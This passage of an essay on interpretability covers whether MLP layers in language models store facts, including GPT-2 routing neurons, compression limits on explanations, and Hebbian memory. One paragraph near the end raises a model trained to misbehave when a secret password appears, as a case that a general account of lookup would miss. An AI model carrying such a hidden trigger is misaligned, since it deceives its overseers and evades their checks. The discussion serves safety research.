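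The argument doesn't rule out every kind of structure. For example, many neurons might each provide weak, independent evidence for an answer, which the network then adds up. The team considered this possibility but had no efficient way to search all hypotheses of this type. Their failure to find readable steps is evidence that such steps are hard to find. The argument that no such steps exist depends on how closely the task resembles pure memorization.

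### Routing in GPT-2's last MLP

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) argues that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small doesn't store facts. It names 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, assigns each a role, and describes the rest as opaque. Seven of the 27 are active on most ordinary text. On average, the layer makes the correct next token more likely when at most four of these seven are active, and less likely when five or more are. The other 20 mostly push the output towards common words, suppress wrong candidates or respond to boundaries in the text.

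Balogh calls this arrangement a routing program but describes it as diagnostic rather than causal. Removing the neuron that signals unusual text changes perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by less than 0.1%. Removing all 20 neurons raises perplexity by 2.1%.

His evidence about facts comes from repeating the search for knowledge neurons on 20 prompts. Eight of the named neurons each ranked in the top 20 by score for at least 16 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, when it should have lowered it if those neurons stored the answer.

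Balogh also added up the contributions of the opaque neurons on 160 factual prompts. The sum ranked the right token in the top ten on only 18 of them. These were mostly phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per second". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

These results are good evidence against fact storage in this layer, but they provide little evidence about other layers. By the last layer, attention heads have usually copied the relevant fact to the position where the model needs it. Balogh accepts earlier evidence that middle MLPs promote correct answers, and he found no comparable set of named neurons in GPT-2's other layers. ROME normally edits earlier layers, so his results don't support his suggestion that those edits change routing instead of stored facts. He tested one small model on encyclopedic text, and the named neurons hold only 0.9% of the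 layer's weights.

### The argument from incompressibility

The memorization view suggests a general argument against short explanations of MLPs:

- Facts are arbitrary, so knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
- Nobody can compress arbitrary data, so a complete description of the facts must be about as long as a list of them.
- Facts take up a large share of the MLP weights.
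- Therefore, no short description of these weights exists.

The claim about compression is the most secure. If each of *F* facts can have any of *N* answers, there are $N^F$ possible tables. A description of *b* bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ of them, so

$$2^b \ge N^F \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \ge F \log_2 N$$

When the number of possible answers grows in proportion to the number of facts *F*, this becomes the limit of order *F* log *F* bits given in Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025). The group constructed an MLP that comes within a constant factor of this limit for some embeddings.

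The formula gives a rough idea of how long a list could be. A million facts with a million possible answers need about 20 million bits. If each weight could hold two bits (an assumption for illustration), storing them would take 10 million weights. At the same rate, the 57 million MLP weights of GPT-2 small could hold about 5.7 million such facts, and the 26.2 billion MLP weights of the dense K2-Horizon model could hold 6.5 gigabytes of data. These figures are capacities and don't measure how much of a trained model consists of facts.

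The athlete example shows that length isn't the only obstacle. A table recording which of three sports each of the 1,500 athletes plays takes 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits (300 bytes), excluding the names. The five MLP layers have about 262 million weights. The table is easy to write out, but it doesn't explain how those weights produce the answers or what else they do.

Real facts are also less arbitrary than the argument assumes. The Google DeepMind team calls many tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals usually take an *s*, so a model only has to memorize exceptions such as "children". Even in the sports task, guesses based on the surname alone were better than chance. If a name made one sport 80% likely and the other two 10% each, the sport would take 0.92 bits to specify instead of 1.58. An explanation could include such rules and list only the facts they fail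 to predict.

The share of MLP weights that store facts is the least certain part of the argument. Niu and colleagues' grammar neurons and the addition latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that MLPs also perform general operations. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* describes a possible way to separate stored facts from these operations. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. Over a large dataset, the average loss rises much more along directions that a shared mechanism uses than along directions used for only a few memorized examples, where it hardly changes.

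The flat directions contain other rarely used patterns besides memorized content, so researchers can't cleanly set that content aside and study a smaller remainder. For example, a general skill that the model seldom needs might look much like a memorized fact.

### Explaining the lookup without the contents

One reply to the whole argument is that people can understand how a database works without reading its entries. A simple kind of memory, called Hebbian, illustrates this. To store pairs of keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, one adds up their products. If the keys have length 1, presenting one of them then returns its value plus some interference:

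$$W = \sum_i v_i\, k_i^{\top}, \qquad W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The interference is small if the keys are nearly perpendicular. The same two formulas explain every retrieval, whether the memory holds ten facts or ten million.

*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that transformer MLPs naturally work as memories of this kind. It gives a formula for constructing an MLP that stores facts at the optimal rate without gradient descent, and reports that transformer blocks can use the resulting MLP for factual recall. The group's earlier post, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), contrasts building such layers with the "forensic" study of trained models.

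A constructed MLP shows that a large lookup can have a short explanation, but trained models may not use the same method. In Pythia, the lookup ran through several interdependent MLP layers, so even a correct formula for one layer would not fully explain it.

Whether an explanation must include the stored facts themselves depends on the question. To explain why a model outputs that Michael Jordan plays basketball, it may be enough to know where the model looks up the sport and which heads copy the answer, since anyone can query the model for that entry. But if a model has learned to misbehave when a certain password appears in its input, a general account of lookup would not reveal that association, which is as arbitrary as any fact. Researchers would have to find the entry without knowing the password.

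### Complete and partial understanding

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, extend the doubt from facts to model behaviour in general. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could explain its behaviour in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They also warn that a compressed explanation leaves out rare cases, where many risks arise.

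They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also cite a poor record of results. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, DeepMind researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and the components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The kilobyte limit makes the target unusually hard to reach. An explanation can be much longer than a paragraph and still be useful if people can look up the part they need, as they do with a technical manual. The warning about rare cases is harder to answer because it also applies to partial explanations. For example, someone who knows only the usual rule for English plurals will wrongly predict "childs".

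Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons. It finds patterns that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. They think this is enough to make substantial progress on safety without explaining individual neurons or circuits.

Nanda and his co-authors also lowered their ambitions after *Fact Finding*, but drew a different conclusion. They recommended treating the early lookup layers as a black box and studying how the model represents the resulting facts and how later layers use them. Researchers would still reverse engineer the parts that matter for a particular question. The probe for athletes' sports is a modest success for this approach, since the team derived it from the model's weights without a labelled training set.

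The two sides therefore agree that a complete account is probably out of reach, but disagree about how much effort to put into studying individual mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott would let such research continue with fewer resources. Partial reverse engineering is worthwhile only if researchers can tell which parts matter before they understand the rest. This was fairly easy for the facts about athletes, because the team could cut away most of the model and check that it still named the right sport, but it is much harder for a behaviour that nobody has yet observed.
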